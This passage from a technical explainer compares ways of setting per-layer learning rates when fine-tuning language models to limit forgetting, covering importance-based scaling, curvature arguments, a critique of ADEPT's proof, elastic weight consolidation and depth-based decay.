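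The printed algorithm also omits the step that rescales scores to between 0 and 1, as the rule requires. It uses the average of gradient times weight directly, and these averages are usually tiny, so every part would train at close to twice the base rate. The algorithm doesn't make clear whether the updates every 500 steps use the general probe data or the new training text. Scores from the new text would slow the parts that the new task relies on, which may not be the ones the old abilities depend on.

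For any of these rules, dividing every multiplier by the average multiplier keeps the average learning rate exactly at the base rate. Wang and colleagues' multipliers of 1, 0.85, 0.6 and 0.9 would become 1.19, 1.01, 0.72 and 1.07. Vysyaraju and colleagues do this in some of their runs, weighting the average by the number of weights in each group. The drawback is that some layers then train faster than the base rate.

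### Setting the rates in an optimizer

The optimizer is the part of the training program that carries out the update steps. Common ones accept the weights in groups, each with its own learning rate, so the method needs no change to the model or the loss:

```
scores = layer importance, measured on the probe data
low, high = min(scores), max(scores)
groups = []

for each layer i:
    rescaled = (scores[i] - low) / (high - low)
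    multiplier = 1 - strength * rescaled
    add to groups: weights of layer i, rate = base_rate * multiplier

add to groups: all other trainable weights, rate = chosen by hand

optimizer = AdamW(groups)
schedule = warmup and decay, as a factor applied to every group
```

The formula doesn't set a rate for weights outside the layers, such as the token table at the input. This table's rate matters in Llama 3.2 1B, where it holds about a fifth of all the weights. The base rate is the obvious default, but freezing the table or giving it a lower rate may be better for retention. It also helps to check that every weight meant for training is in exactly one parameter group, because the optimizer will never update a weight that is missing from all of them.

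Most fine-tuning runs change the learning rate over time. Warmup raises it from near zero over the first steps, and decay then lowers it towards the end. The layer multiplier combines with both by multiplication:

rate of layer i at a given step = base rate × schedule factor at that step × multiplier of layer i

ADEPT's runs, for example, warm up over the first 3% of steps to a peak learning rate of 0.00003, then decay. Under this schedule, a layer with a multiplier of 0.6 would peak at 0.000018 and fall to 0.000009 when the schedule factor had decayed to one half. At every step, it would train at 60% of the rate of a layer with a multiplier of 1. This ratio would not hold if the schedule decayed every group to the same nonzero minimum, because all the layers would end the run at the same learning rate.

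If importance is measured again during training, the new multipliers should replace the old ones without restarting the schedule, as in ADEPT. But a sudden change of rate can be harmful. He and colleagues found that switching gradually over 50 steps gave a perplexity of 17.03, compared with 17.18 for switching at once. Many schedulers recalculate each group's rate from its initial value, so a change to only the current rate may be overwritten at the next step.

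A layer's multiplier, such as 0.6, has to be applied to its learning rate. Multiplying the loss by 0.6 can't single out a layer, because all the layers share one loss. Multiplying one layer's gradients by 0.6 would single it out, but Adam cancels any constant factor in the gradients.

AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step to discourage large weights. In most implementations this fraction is the learning rate times a fixed coefficient, so a layer with a multiplier of 0.6 shrinks at 60% of the normal speed. The slower shrinking helps retention, since weight decay pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values. The effect is small in a short run. Over 1,600 steps at a constant rate of 0.00001 with a coefficient of 0.1, weight decay alone shrinks a weight by 0.16% at the base rate and by 0.10% with a multiplier of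 0.6. Over long runs, it can noticeably change the size of the weights and therefore the relative effect of a given step. Vysyaraju and colleagues warn that the effective rates of layers can then differ from the ones the user set.

In some implementations, weight decay doesn't depend on the learning rate, so a layer with a multiplier of 0 would receive no updates from the data but its weights would still shrink towards zero. The safest way to freeze a layer is to leave it out of the optimizer.

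### Compute and memory

Measuring importance accounts for most of the extra computation, but it doesn't take much. Computing gradient scores on a thirtieth of the training data, the share Wang and colleagues used for their deletion test, takes about a thirtieth of the computation of one pass through the training set. ADEPT's bypass scores for Qwen3-8B need 37 passes over 580 questions, or about 21,500 evaluations of short texts without gradients. This is also negligible compared with training on ADEPT's medical text, which has about 16 billion tokens.

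Computing gradient scores requires storing the gradients, which take up 16 gigabytes for 8 billion weights at two bytes each. Full fine-tuning already needs this memory, so a machine that can do the fine-tuning can also compute the scores. Afterwards, only one number per layer has to be kept. Özgün and colleagues point out that storing a score for every weight doubles the memory needed to save a model, which is one reason they tried averaging over filters.

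Training itself takes about the same time and memory as ordinary full fine-tuning, because every layer still needs gradients and Adam's two running averages. Training Qwen3-8B on medical text took 3 days and 15 hours with ADEPT, compared with 8 days and 9 hours for full training, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this saving to updating only a few layers near the output. Lowering a layer's learning rate saves no time or memory, and even setting it to zero saves little unless the program also stops computing and storing the gradients and running averages for that layer's weights.

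### Choosing λ

Choosing λ properly takes more compute, since each value needs its own fine-tuning run. It also requires data that the model has not trained on. The old abilities and the new task should each have one set of examples for choosing λ and another kept unused until the final test. The probe data should be separate from all of these sets, and the old-ability tests should also cover skills that the probe data leaves out. Otherwise the search may favour a λ that protects little beyond the probe questions.

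The base learning rate needs tuning, with one rate for all layers, before any λ is tried. Otherwise, layer-wise rates can look useful only because they change the overall speed of learning. On ConvNeXt, an image network, the layer-wise scheme that Vysyaraju and colleagues tested scored 3.4 points above an untuned single rate but 2.4 points below a tuned one.

A reasonable search would try λ values of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each with perhaps three base rates, because a larger λ slows learning and may raise the best base rate. These 15 runs may be practical only on a smaller model or a sample of the data. The importance profile can change with model size, so the final choice still needs checking on the full model.

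The rule for choosing the best run should be fixed in advance, and it can't depend on retention alone. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors. Standard fine-tuning raised accuracy on those facts from 53.5% to 83.5% but lowered performance on four general tests by 9.6 points. Using a small learning rate for the whole model reduced that drop to 1.5 points, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%. Choosing by retention alone would favor the second run.

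Prashant and colleagues avoid this by tuning each baseline method, choosing the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) with the best new-task validation score, and then measuring forgetting on general tests. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it is not ideal for choosing λ, because a tiny gain on the new task would outweigh a large loss of old abilities. A better rule is to choose the run that forgets least among those within, say, one point of the best new-task score. If the best run scored 80.0, a run at 79.3 with 4 points of forgetting would beat one at 79.9 with 6. Where some old ability must not fall below a certain level, the first step should be to discard the runs that fall below it.

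A small test set can make this choice unreliable. At 70% accuracy, the standard error on a 1,000-question test is about 1.4 percentage points, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance. The leading settings should therefore be run several times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. If two values of λ remain indistinguishable, the smaller one is the better default because it stays closer to ordinary fine-tuning.

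The final test should compare the chosen λ with the tuned single rate and with a rate-matched control, in which every layer trains at the scheme's average rate. Another run with the scores shuffled among the layers would show whether it matters which layers the scheme slows. He et al. made a similar check in pretraining. With one rate for every layer, perplexity was 17.86. Setting the rates by their scores lowered it to 17.03, while assigning the rates at random raised it slightly to 17.97.

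## Why slower layers should forget less

Wang and colleagues present slower updates for important layers as a hypothesis and don't derive it. The usual argument for it applies the Taylor expansion behind the importance scores to the small movements of fine-tuning. If a weight moves by d from its pretrained value, and the old loss has gradient g and curvature h for that weight, then

rise in old loss ≈ sum of (g × d) + ½ × sum of (h × d²)

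The old loss is the loss on the original abilities, so its rise measures forgetting. The full expansion also includes terms for pairs of weights, which matter when changing one weight offsets or worsens the effect of changing another.

The first sum, the gradient term, should be small because training drives the gradient towards zero. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) drops the term for this reason. Dropping it is reasonable for the pretraining data as a whole, but less safe for a single ability such as maths, because the gradient on maths problems can be large and still cancel against the gradient on other text. Fine-tuning could then raise or lower the loss on maths from the first step.

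Without the gradient term, only the curvature matters. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the result as

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature along the direction of movement

Fine-tuning should forget less if the weights move a shorter distance or in directions where the old loss is flatter. Lowering the learning rate for the whole model mainly shortens the distance. Layer-wise rates can also shift the movement toward flatter directions, if the layers with high importance scores are the ones where the old loss curves most.

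### A two-weight example

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both 0 after pretraining. The old loss is ½(9x² + y²), so its curvature is 9 for x and 1 for y. The new loss is ½(x + y − 1)², and any pair of weights that adds up to 1 solves the new task perfectly. The new loss always has the same gradient for x as for y, so the two weights move in proportion to their learning rates. Training to the end gives:

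| Rates for x and y | End point | Distance moved | Curvature along the path | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 and 1 | (0.375, 0.625) | 0.73 | 3.1 | 0.83 |
| 1/9 and 1 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.91 | 1.1 | 0.45 |
| 0 and 1 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0.6 | (0.625, 0.375) | 0.73 | 6.9 | 1.83 |

Setting λ = 0.4 gives the most important layer a multiplier of 0.6, and applying that multiplier to x reduces forgetting by a third. Learning rates inversely proportional to the curvature reduce it by almost two thirds, and they reach the solution of the new task with the lowest old loss. Freezing x causes slightly more forgetting than these rates do, because y alone must change to fit the new task. If a bad importance score slows y instead of x, forgetting rises by 46% (last row).

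The runs that slow x forget less even though their weights end up further from the start, so the improvement comes entirely from the direction in which the weights move. Shu, Mu and Dai (2026), in *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less*, similarly separate direction from size when they compare two kinds of update. They match the expected squared size of the steps so that a method can't look protective just because it moves the weights less. They also note that if the curvature were fully known, the best rule would steer updates in the flattest directions.

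Slowing x makes training take longer. At the same base rate, training takes about 1.25 times as many steps with a multiplier of 0.6 and 1.8 times as many with 1/9. In this example, raising both rates until they average 1 again removes the delay. Rates of 0.2 and 1.8 reach (0.1, 0.9) as quickly as equal rates reach (0.5, 0.5).

The end points follow from a general result for linear models that have more weights than examples. As Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) explain in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, gradient descent from zero with a fixed rate for each weight ends at the exact solution with the smallest value of

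sum of (distance moved by a weight)² ÷ (rate of that weight)

If each rate is 1 divided by the curvature, this becomes the sum of h × d², which is twice the forgetting in the Taylor approximation. These rates therefore lead to the solution that forgets least, as long as the terms for pairs of weights are negligible. The result covers only fixed rates, whereas Adam keeps rescaling each weight's step. Adam would still end at the same points in the two-weight example because x and y always have identical gradients.

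### When slowing only delays the damage

Now suppose that the new task requires x = 1, with a new loss of ½(x − 1)². Only x can solve it, and the solution has an old loss of 4.5 whatever the learning rate. With plain gradient descent at a rate of 0.1, a multiplier of 0.6 for x has this effect:

| Steps | Old loss, full rate | Old loss, slowed | New loss, full rate | New loss, slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
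| 10 | 1.91 | 0.96 | 0.061 | 0.145 |
| 50 | 4.45 | 4.10 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 4.50 | 4.48 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

After 10 steps, slowing x seems to have halved the forgetting, but the model has also learned less. Stopping the ordinary run after 6 steps would have given almost the same result, with an old loss of 0.99 and a new loss of 0.141. Mirzadeh and colleagues note more generally that once training converges on the new task, the distance moved depends only on where the solution lies.

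Stopping early helps in itself, because forgetting grows with the square of the distance. In the first example with equal rates, the halfway point (0.25, 0.25) has three quarters of the improvement on the new task but a quarter of the final forgetting. The sum of the two losses falls until both weights reach 1/7, then rises. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) describes the same sequence in networks that learn one task after another. At first the network learns the new task with little interference, then the gain on the new task and the harm to the old one balance, and after that further training does more harm than good.

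Layer-wise rates can improve on early stopping when the new task involves several weights. Suppose the task requires both x = 1 and y = 1, so there is again only one solution, with an old loss of 5. If training stops once the new loss has fallen from 1 to 0.22, the old loss is 1.42 with equal rates and 1.12 with a multiplier of 0.6 for x. Slowing x means that more of the progress on the new task comes from changing y, which raises the old loss less than changing x does. This advantage disappears if training continues to the end.

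Slower layers should therefore reduce forgetting when the new task has several solutions or when training stops early. Both conditions are plausible for a language model, which has billions of weights and is often trained on its fine-tuning data only once or a few times. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, argue that because many settings of the weights perform equally well, a large network is likely to have a solution to the new task close to its old weights. A better solution may well have existed for the meal models from the first section, since nothing in their English training data required them to stop answering other users in their own languages. But if the new examples paired French questions with English answers, every solution would lose the old behaviour on those questions, whatever the learning rates.

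### How far the approximation holds

The Taylor argument assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. Watts and colleagues tested this on language models with 60 million weights, which they pretrained on 12 to 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on code. For each run, they predicted the rise in pretraining loss from the curvature term alone, using the actual movement of the weights. The prediction was close at low fine-tuning rates. It was usually too high, and the overestimate grew with the rate. It was also less accurate for models with longer pretraining. Because the formula mostly overestimates forgetting, the curvature term is a rough upper limit on it. Reducing the term lowers that limit, but forgetting won't necessarily fall by the same amount.

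The same experiments give good evidence that forgetting depends on curvature as well as distance. Watts and colleagues pretrained some models with sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each gradient at nearby weights with slightly higher loss and so favours flat regions of the loss. When these models and ordinary ones were fine-tuned to the same loss on code, the pretraining loss rose by 0.1 for the sharpness-aware models and by 0.5 for the ordinary ones. The pretraining loss of the sharpness-aware models was flatter along the direction of fine-tuning, and Watts and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to this rather than to smaller steps. Sharpness-aware minimization changes the curvature itself, whereas layer-wise learning rates have to limit movement in directions where the curvature is high.

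*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) points out that the curvature bound on forgetting gives no useful guarantee once the weights move too far for the quadratic approximation to hold. But the paper still found a clear correlation between curvature and forgetting in networks whose weights had moved that far.

### ADEPT's proof

Zhang and colleagues go further than a general argument and try to prove which learning rates are best. Their proof concerns the parts within the layers that ADEPT duplicates, but the mathematics would be the same for whole layers. It starts from an upper bound:

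forgetting ≤ sum of (g × d) + ½ × β × sum of d²

Here β is a ceiling on the curvature of the old loss, and it is the same for every weight. Next, they bound the movement. If G is the largest new-task gradient of any weight, then T steps of gradient descent at rate η move a weight by at most T × η × G. They give part i a number of weights nᵢ, an importance Iᵢ and a rate ηᵢ, and take Iᵢ as the size of the old-loss gradient. The bound becomes

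forgetting ≤ a × sum of (nᵢ × Iᵢ × ηᵢ) + b × sum of (nᵢ × ηᵢ²)

with a = TG and b = ½βT²G². Rates of zero would minimise this, so Zhang and colleagues require the average rate over all N weights to stay at a fixed value:

sum of (nᵢ × ηᵢ) = N × η_avg

They solve the problem with a Lagrangian, a standard tool for minimising something under a constraint. It adds the constraint to the bound with an unknown constant μ:

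bound + μ × (sum of (nᵢ × ηᵢ) − N × η_avg)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each ηᵢ is zero. Dividing by nᵢ gives

a × Iᵢ + 2b × ηᵢ + μ = 0

In other words, a small increase in the learning rate must add the same amount per weight to the bound in every part, or shifting some of the rate from one part to another would lower the total. Using the constraint to eliminate μ leaves

best ηᵢ = η_avg − (a ÷ 2b) × (Iᵢ − average importance)

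The best learning rate falls linearly as importance rises. Zhang and colleagues set the rate to 2 × (1 − importance) × base rate, which they describe as a simplified version of this result. Wang and colleagues' formula is also linear, so the proof appears to support both formulas.

### What the proof leaves out

The slope of the line is a ÷ 2b, which works out to 1 ÷ (βTG). It shrinks as the number of training steps grows, while the slope of ADEPT's rule is always twice the base rate. The next table uses four equal parts with importance scores from the previous section. It compares a short run, chosen so that the proof's slope equals the base rate, with a run ten times as long. The table lists all rates as multiples of the base rate.

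| Importance | Proof, short run | Proof, long run | ADEPT's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.375 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0 |

The proof gives almost equal rates for the long run. It would give the most important part a negative rate for a run a tenth as long as the short one, because it doesn't require rates to be positive. The proof's slope matches ADEPT's rule at only one training length.

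The slope shrinks because importance enters the bound only through the gradient term, which grows in proportion to T. The curvature term grows with T² and soon outweighs it. With the same β for every weight, the curvature term is smallest when all the rates are equal. This is a serious problem for the proof, because the gradient term should be close to zero in a well-trained model. If it is exactly zero, every Iᵢ is zero and the best rates are all the same. The proof thus gets its unequal rates from the term that matters less, and by using one β it leaves out the differences in curvature that could justify them.

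Those differences seem to be large. In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) show that when the weights change slightly, the shift in a model's predictions is ½ × Fisher information × d², summed over the weights and ignoring interactions between pairs of weights. Fisher information therefore serves as the curvature. In Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights, they found that it was generally high in the early layers, fell with depth and rose again at the end. They measured it on the maths and code that the models were about to learn, so the values for old abilities could differ, but there is no reason to expect those to be equal across layers.

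The proof also changes its definition of importance from the size of the gradient to weight times gradient, then back to the gradient in the bound. ADEPT itself uses weight times gradient, which estimates the damage from deleting a weight rather than from moving it slightly.

Zhang and colleagues list several simplifying assumptions, including plain gradient descent. Replacing it with Adam barely changes the form of the result. With Adam, a weight moves by at most roughly T × η, so G drops out and the slope becomes 1 ÷ (βT).

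Treating the layers as independent is riskier, because changes to different layers can offset each other. Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that ADEPT always leaves at least one frozen layer between the layers it trains, but full fine-tuning changes every layer at once. If the old loss in the two-weight example had an extra term of −2xy, the best solution would be about (0.21, 0.79), with an old loss of 0.18. Rates inverse to each weight's own curvature would still lead to (0.1, 0.9), with an old loss of 0.27. They would slow x too much, since moving x further would offset some of the damage from y.

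### Rates inverse to curvature

The method of the proof gives a more convincing rule if each part has its own curvature hᵢ and the gradient term is zero. The task is then to minimise the sum of nᵢ × hᵢ × ηᵢ² at a fixed average rate. At the minimum, hᵢ × ηᵢ is the same for every part, so

best ηᵢ = constant ÷ hᵢ

For curvatures of 9 and 1 and an average rate of 1, this gives the rates of 0.2 and 1.8 from the two-weight example.

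The average learning rate is a poor measure of how much the model learns, however, because the new task may depend much more on some parts of the model than on others. It is fairer to fix how much the new task's loss falls, which for small steps of gradient descent is the sum of rate × (new-task gradient)². The best rates are still inversely proportional to curvature, and this result no longer assumes equal new-task gradients. Adam largely removes gradient size from the steps, so the same calculation gives rates proportional to the new-task gradient divided by the curvature. With Adam, then, a layer that matters to the old abilities should still learn fairly fast if the new task has the most to gain from changing it. None of the importance formulas in the previous section includes the new-task gradient.

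For layers with curvatures of 1, 2, 5 and 10, inverse rates give multipliers of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, while Wang and colleagues' linear formula with λ = 0.9 gives 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Inverse rates also work better when all the scores are close together. Scores from 100 to 103, as in the earlier example, would give rates within 3% of one another. But a layer with a score near zero would get an enormous rate relative to the others, so any practical version needs an upper limit. The scores would also have to measure curvature, which Fisher information roughly does but gradient times weight does not.

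A single learning rate per layer is crude, as LoKI's scores for rows within a layer suggested. Cosentino (2026) proves in *PLATE* that an update causes no forgetting if it leaves each layer's response to every old input unchanged. Such an update could be entirely within an important layer, where a low learning rate would slow it for no benefit. Cosentino also proves that when protection is only approximate, some allowed direction still raises the old loss by an amount that grows with the square of the distance moved in that direction. Layer-wise rates above zero don't rule out any direction, so they can reduce typical forgetting but not the worst case.

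### Slowing weights and pulling them back

Elastic weight consolidation, the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, uses similar information in a different way. It adds a penalty to the new loss:

total loss = new loss + ½ × strength × sum of (Fisher information × d²)

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights. Their abstract describes the method as "selectively slowing down learning", but the penalty acts differently from a lower learning rate. The spring exerts no force at the start, when d is zero, and pulls harder as the weight moves away. A lower learning rate slows a weight from the first step but never pulls it back.

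The two methods therefore end in different places. With a lower rate, training stops only where the new-task gradient is zero. With a penalty, it stops where the pull of the old weights balances the new-task gradient. The results for the two-weight model, after training to the end, are:

| Method | x + y = 1: old loss | x + y = 1: new loss | x = 1: old loss | x = 1: new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
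| Equal rates | 1.25 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Rates inverse to curvature | 0.45 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Penalty, strength 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.003 | 1.25 | 0.11 |
| Penalty, strength 1 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.045 | 0.405 |

A weak penalty and inverse rates lead to nearly the same solution when the new task has several. If the task has only one, the penalty limits forgetting by leaving the task partly unlearned. At full strength, it prevents almost all the forgetting in the last example but also most of the learning, since the loss on the new task started at 0.5. The right balance depends on how much the old ability is worth, and it can be set by adjusting the penalty strength. With layer-wise rates, the only comparable control is when to stop training.

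### Natural continual learning

*Natural continual learning*, by Kao, Jensen and colleagues (2021), derives a method that both scales the steps and pulls the weights back towards their old values. They take a Bayesian approach, using how probable the old data make each setting of the weights as the starting point, or prior, for the new task. They approximate this prior with a bell curve centred on the old weights, narrow for weights that the old data determine precisely and wide for the rest. The curve's precision, the inverse of its squared width, is the curvature of the old loss plus that of any earlier prior. They estimate this precision with Fisher information.

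Combining this prior with the new data gives the same kind of penalty as elastic weight consolidation. Kao and colleagues then ask which step improves the combined objective most while ½ × the sum of (precision × step²) stays below a fixed limit. This limit caps the approximate damage that one step can do to the old task. If we ignore pairs of weights and write h for the precision, the answer is

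step = rate × (−new-task gradient ÷ h − d)

The first part is an ordinary gradient step with a learning rate inversely proportional to importance. The second pulls every weight back towards its old value at the same relative speed, because dividing by h cancels the importance in the penalty. Layer-wise scaling resembles only the first part, and it uses one number per layer instead of a full set of precisions.

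Kao and colleagues compare the penalty, scaled steps, and the two combined on a problem with two weights. The penalty alone eventually reaches a good compromise between the tasks, but the model temporarily forgets the old task along the way. With scaled steps alone, the weights move along a flat direction of the old loss and the model retains the old task for a while, but the weights then drift to the best solution for the new task. They warn that such methods can forget catastrophically in long training unless the learning rate is exactly zero in the directions that interfere. Combining the two keeps the old loss low throughout and ends at the compromise. In a second version, where the new loss has more than one valley, the penalty alone can settle in a valley where the old task is lost, while the combined method finds one that preserves the old task.

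Their experiments also suggest that scaling the steps can help even when a penalty is already in use. They trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on six tasks in turn. A penalty with the same objective and the same approximation of the curvature, trained with Adam, failed badly at its theoretical strength of 1 but became competitive at strengths between 100 and 1,000. Raising the strength only in the calculation that scales the steps, while leaving the penalty's pull at 1, also prevented this failure. So in these networks, the size of the steps in important directions strongly affected forgetting. But the scaling used a detailed estimate of the curvature within each weight matrix, which is far more precise than a single learning rate for a whole transformer layer.

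## Rates set by depth or by search

Researchers have also given layers different learning rates without scoring each layer's importance. Some set each rate by the layer's position in the network. Others try many combinations of rates and keep the ones that work best.

### A fixed ratio between layers

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, introduced depth-based decay for a language model with three layers. The model was an LSTM, a recurrent network of the kind that transformers later replaced. They choose a rate for the last layer by training that layer alone, then work downwards:

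rate of a layer = rate of the layer above ÷ 2.6

Over four layers, this gives multipliers of 1, 0.38, 0.15 and 0.06. Over 32 layers, the lowest layer trains at about one seven-trillionth of the base rate. With Adam and a base rate of 0.00001, most of such a network would hardly change. When a weight of 0.01 is stored in the usual 32 bits, rounding erases any step smaller than about 0.0000000005, so weights of that size would change only in the top 11 layers.

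Transformers therefore need a milder ratio. Their recipes usually state it as a decay factor below 1:

multiplier of a layer = factor ^ (number of layers above it)

| Decay factor | Lowest of 4 layers | Lowest of 32 layers | Average over 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 (1 ÷ 2.6) | 0.06 | 1 in 7 trillion | 0.05 |
| 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.0000016 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.00013 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.001 | 0.16 |
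| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Multiplying the learning rate by about 0.91 at each layer down gives a 32-layer model the same ratio between top and bottom rates as Howard and Ruder's rule gives a four-layer one. *ELECTRA* (2020), which introduced a family of text models, similarly uses a factor of 0.8 for a 12-layer model and 0.9 for a 24-layer one. In both, the lowest layer's rate is about 0.09 times the top layer's.

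Image transformers tend to use stronger decay, and their recipes differ on whether the decay factor should change with depth. *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (2023) uses 0.65 for a 12-layer model and 0.8 for a 24-layer one, while *Learning with Unmasked Tokens Drives Stronger Vision Learners* (2023) uses 0.65 for both. *VisionLLaMA* (2024) uses 0.45 because its model overfitted at 0.75. The best factor can also depend on the task. *Funnel-Transformer* (2020) uses 0.75 for one reading-comprehension test and no decay for another.

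A factor that suits one kind of data may not suit another. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) fine-tuned EVA-02, an image transformer, on microscope images of cells. The factor of 0.70 from EVA-02's original recipe gave 90.5% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for a single rate for all layers and 91.1% for a factor of 0.85.

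The decay factor and the base rate need tuning together, since strong decay also lowers the average rate across layers. *CLIP Itself is a Strong Fine-tuner* (2022) found that stronger decay worked better with a larger base rate.

### What depth-based decay assumes

Howard and Ruder give the lower layers smaller learning rates because of earlier research on image networks. That research found that the first layers detect general features, such as edges, while the last layers detect features specific to the training task. They assume that language models are organised the same way, so that the lower layers hold the general knowledge worth keeping.

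Measured importance only partly supports this, since it peaked fairly early in most models but not in Wang and colleagues' 1B model. The layers that Qwen3-8B needs for maths include 6, 23 and 35, and a decay factor of 0.9 per layer would multiply their learning rates by 0.05, 0.28 and 1. Layer 35 would get no protection because it is the last layer.

A layer can also matter to the model's old abilities without holding general knowledge. If the upper layers are specific to what the model did before, changing them quickly makes sense only when nobody needs the old behaviour. Howard and Ruder were turning a word-prediction model into a text classifier, so they had little reason to preserve its word predictions. Someone who fine-tunes a chat assistant usually wants it to keep following instructions and answering in the user's language, and the layers that control this could be near the output.

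The assumption that upper layers should adapt first persists in more recent work. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) adapts a text model to speech by unfreezing 32 layers from the top down. Each layer starts training 5,000 steps after the one above it, so the lowest layer stays frozen for the first 155,000 steps.

### How well depth-based decay works

Howard and Ruder tested their rule on film reviews (IMDb), questions (TREC-6) and news articles (AG). They combined it with two other techniques. The first is a schedule that raises the learning rate quickly and then lowers it slowly. The second is gradual unfreezing, which trains the last layer first and adds one lower layer per epoch (a pass through the data). The validation errors, in per cent, were:

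| Training of the classifier | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Depth-based rates | 5.57 | 6.21 | 5.62 |
| Schedule and gradual unfreezing | 5.04 | 6.02 | 5.35 |
| All three | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

Depth-based rates helped on all three datasets when used alone, but added little to the other two techniques. The comparison in the first two rows is also uneven, because the single rate was 0.001 while the depth-based run used 0.01 for its top layer. Its top three layers all had higher rates than any layer in the single-rate run. Some of the improvement may come from faster training in those layers rather than from protecting the lower ones.

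None of these figures measures forgetting. Howard and Ruder infer it from the validation error on the new task, which rose after the first few epochs of ordinary fine-tuning but stayed stable with their method. Overfitting to a small dataset would produce the same curve. A direct test would have checked how well the model still predicted Wikipedia text, which it had learned to do in pretraining. *FinBERT* (2019), which applied the same techniques to financial text, also treats a rise in validation loss as a sign of forgetting. In its experiments, adding depth-based rates to the schedule made results worse, although all three techniques together did best.

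Gains on transformers have been small. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) recommends a factor of 0.95 for BERT, an early transformer for text. On IMDb, this factor gave a test error of 5.40%, compared with 5.42% for a single rate, a difference of about five reviews in 25,000. A factor of 0.85 raised the error to 5.65%.

Results also depend on how well the base rate was chosen. Vysyaraju and colleagues applied Howard and Ruder's rule to six image networks trained from scratch. The rule beat a single rate in two of them at a base rate of 0.01 and in five at 0.1. These networks had no pretrained knowledge to protect, so the rule probably helped at the higher rate mainly by slowing training that was too fast.

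### A benchmark of 18 strategies

The opposite problem, training that is too slow, probably explains a recent poor result for depth-based decay. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Engineering*, compared 18 ways of setting learning rates, including Howard and Ruder's ratio of 2.6. Three of their five datasets used DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT. The test accuracies were:

| Strategy | RTE | TREC-6 | IMDb |
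|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, one rate | 60.3% | 97.6% | 90.7% |
| Depth-based rates | 57.8% | 84.6% | 88.6% |
| Depth-based rates with Howard and Ruder's schedule | 55.2% | 43.6% | 85.4% |

Yao and colleagues kept default base rates instead of tuning one for each strategy. Over six layers, a ratio of 2.6 between adjacent layers cuts the average multiplier to 0.27 and the lowest to 0.008. The TREC-6 runs lasted only about 860 steps, which may have been too few at such low rates. The IMDb runs lasted about 2,300 steps, and there the gap between depth-based rates and AdamW was only 2.1 points. Yao and colleagues also don't state which optimizer the depth-based runs used, so the layer rates may not be the only difference from AdamW.

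They explain the TREC-6 result differently, arguing that slow lower layers can't learn features from scratch. But their paper lists TREC-6 as fine-tuning in the description of the experiments and calls it training from scratch in the abstract and analysis. Fine-tuning seems more likely, since AdamW reached 97.6% after five passes through about 5,500 questions, while Howard and Ruder's network had a validation error of 13.4% on the same dataset without pretraining.

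The benchmark is good evidence that a ratio of 2.6 with an untuned base rate can seriously hinder new learning in a transformer. It did not measure forgetting, so the slower runs may have retained more of DistilBERT's pretrained knowledge.

### Setting how far each layer moves

*AutoLR* (Ro and Choi, 2021) starts from the same assumption about depth but controls how much the weights change. Ro and Choi fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, to match pictures of birds by species. With a single learning rate, the early layers changed most and the late layers least, the reverse of what the assumption calls for.

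AutoLR measures the average change per weight in each layer after every epoch and compares it with a target that grows with depth. It then corrects the rates:

new rate = old rate × target change ÷ actual change

AutoLR repeats the epoch with corrected rates if the layers are too far from the intended order. Ro and Choi also removed the network's top two blocks, which they found unhelpful for the new task. The share of pictures whose closest match was the right species rose from 63.9% to 67.0% with the blocks removed, and to 70.1% when AutoLR was also used. They did not test whether the network could still do its original task.

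Ro and Choi used stochastic gradient descent, so a single rate may not produce the same pattern in a language model trained with Adam. Their method is still a reminder that a layer's learning rate doesn't determine how far its weights move, and that this movement is easy to measure.

### Searching for the rates

A search can set learning rates without assuming which layers matter. In *Intelligent Learning Rate Distribution to reduce Catastrophic Forgetting in Transformers* (2024), Kenneweg, Schulz and colleagues searched for rates that let BERT learn two tasks in a row. They divided the model into ten parts: the token embeddings, eight groups of one or two encoder layers, and a new output layer. Each part could have any rate from 0.0000001 to 0.001.

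Each trial fine-tuned BERT on one task and then on another, and its score was the sum of the final accuracies on both. Bayesian optimization used earlier results to predict which rates were worth trying next. A companion method, Hyperband, saves computation by stopping weak trials early.

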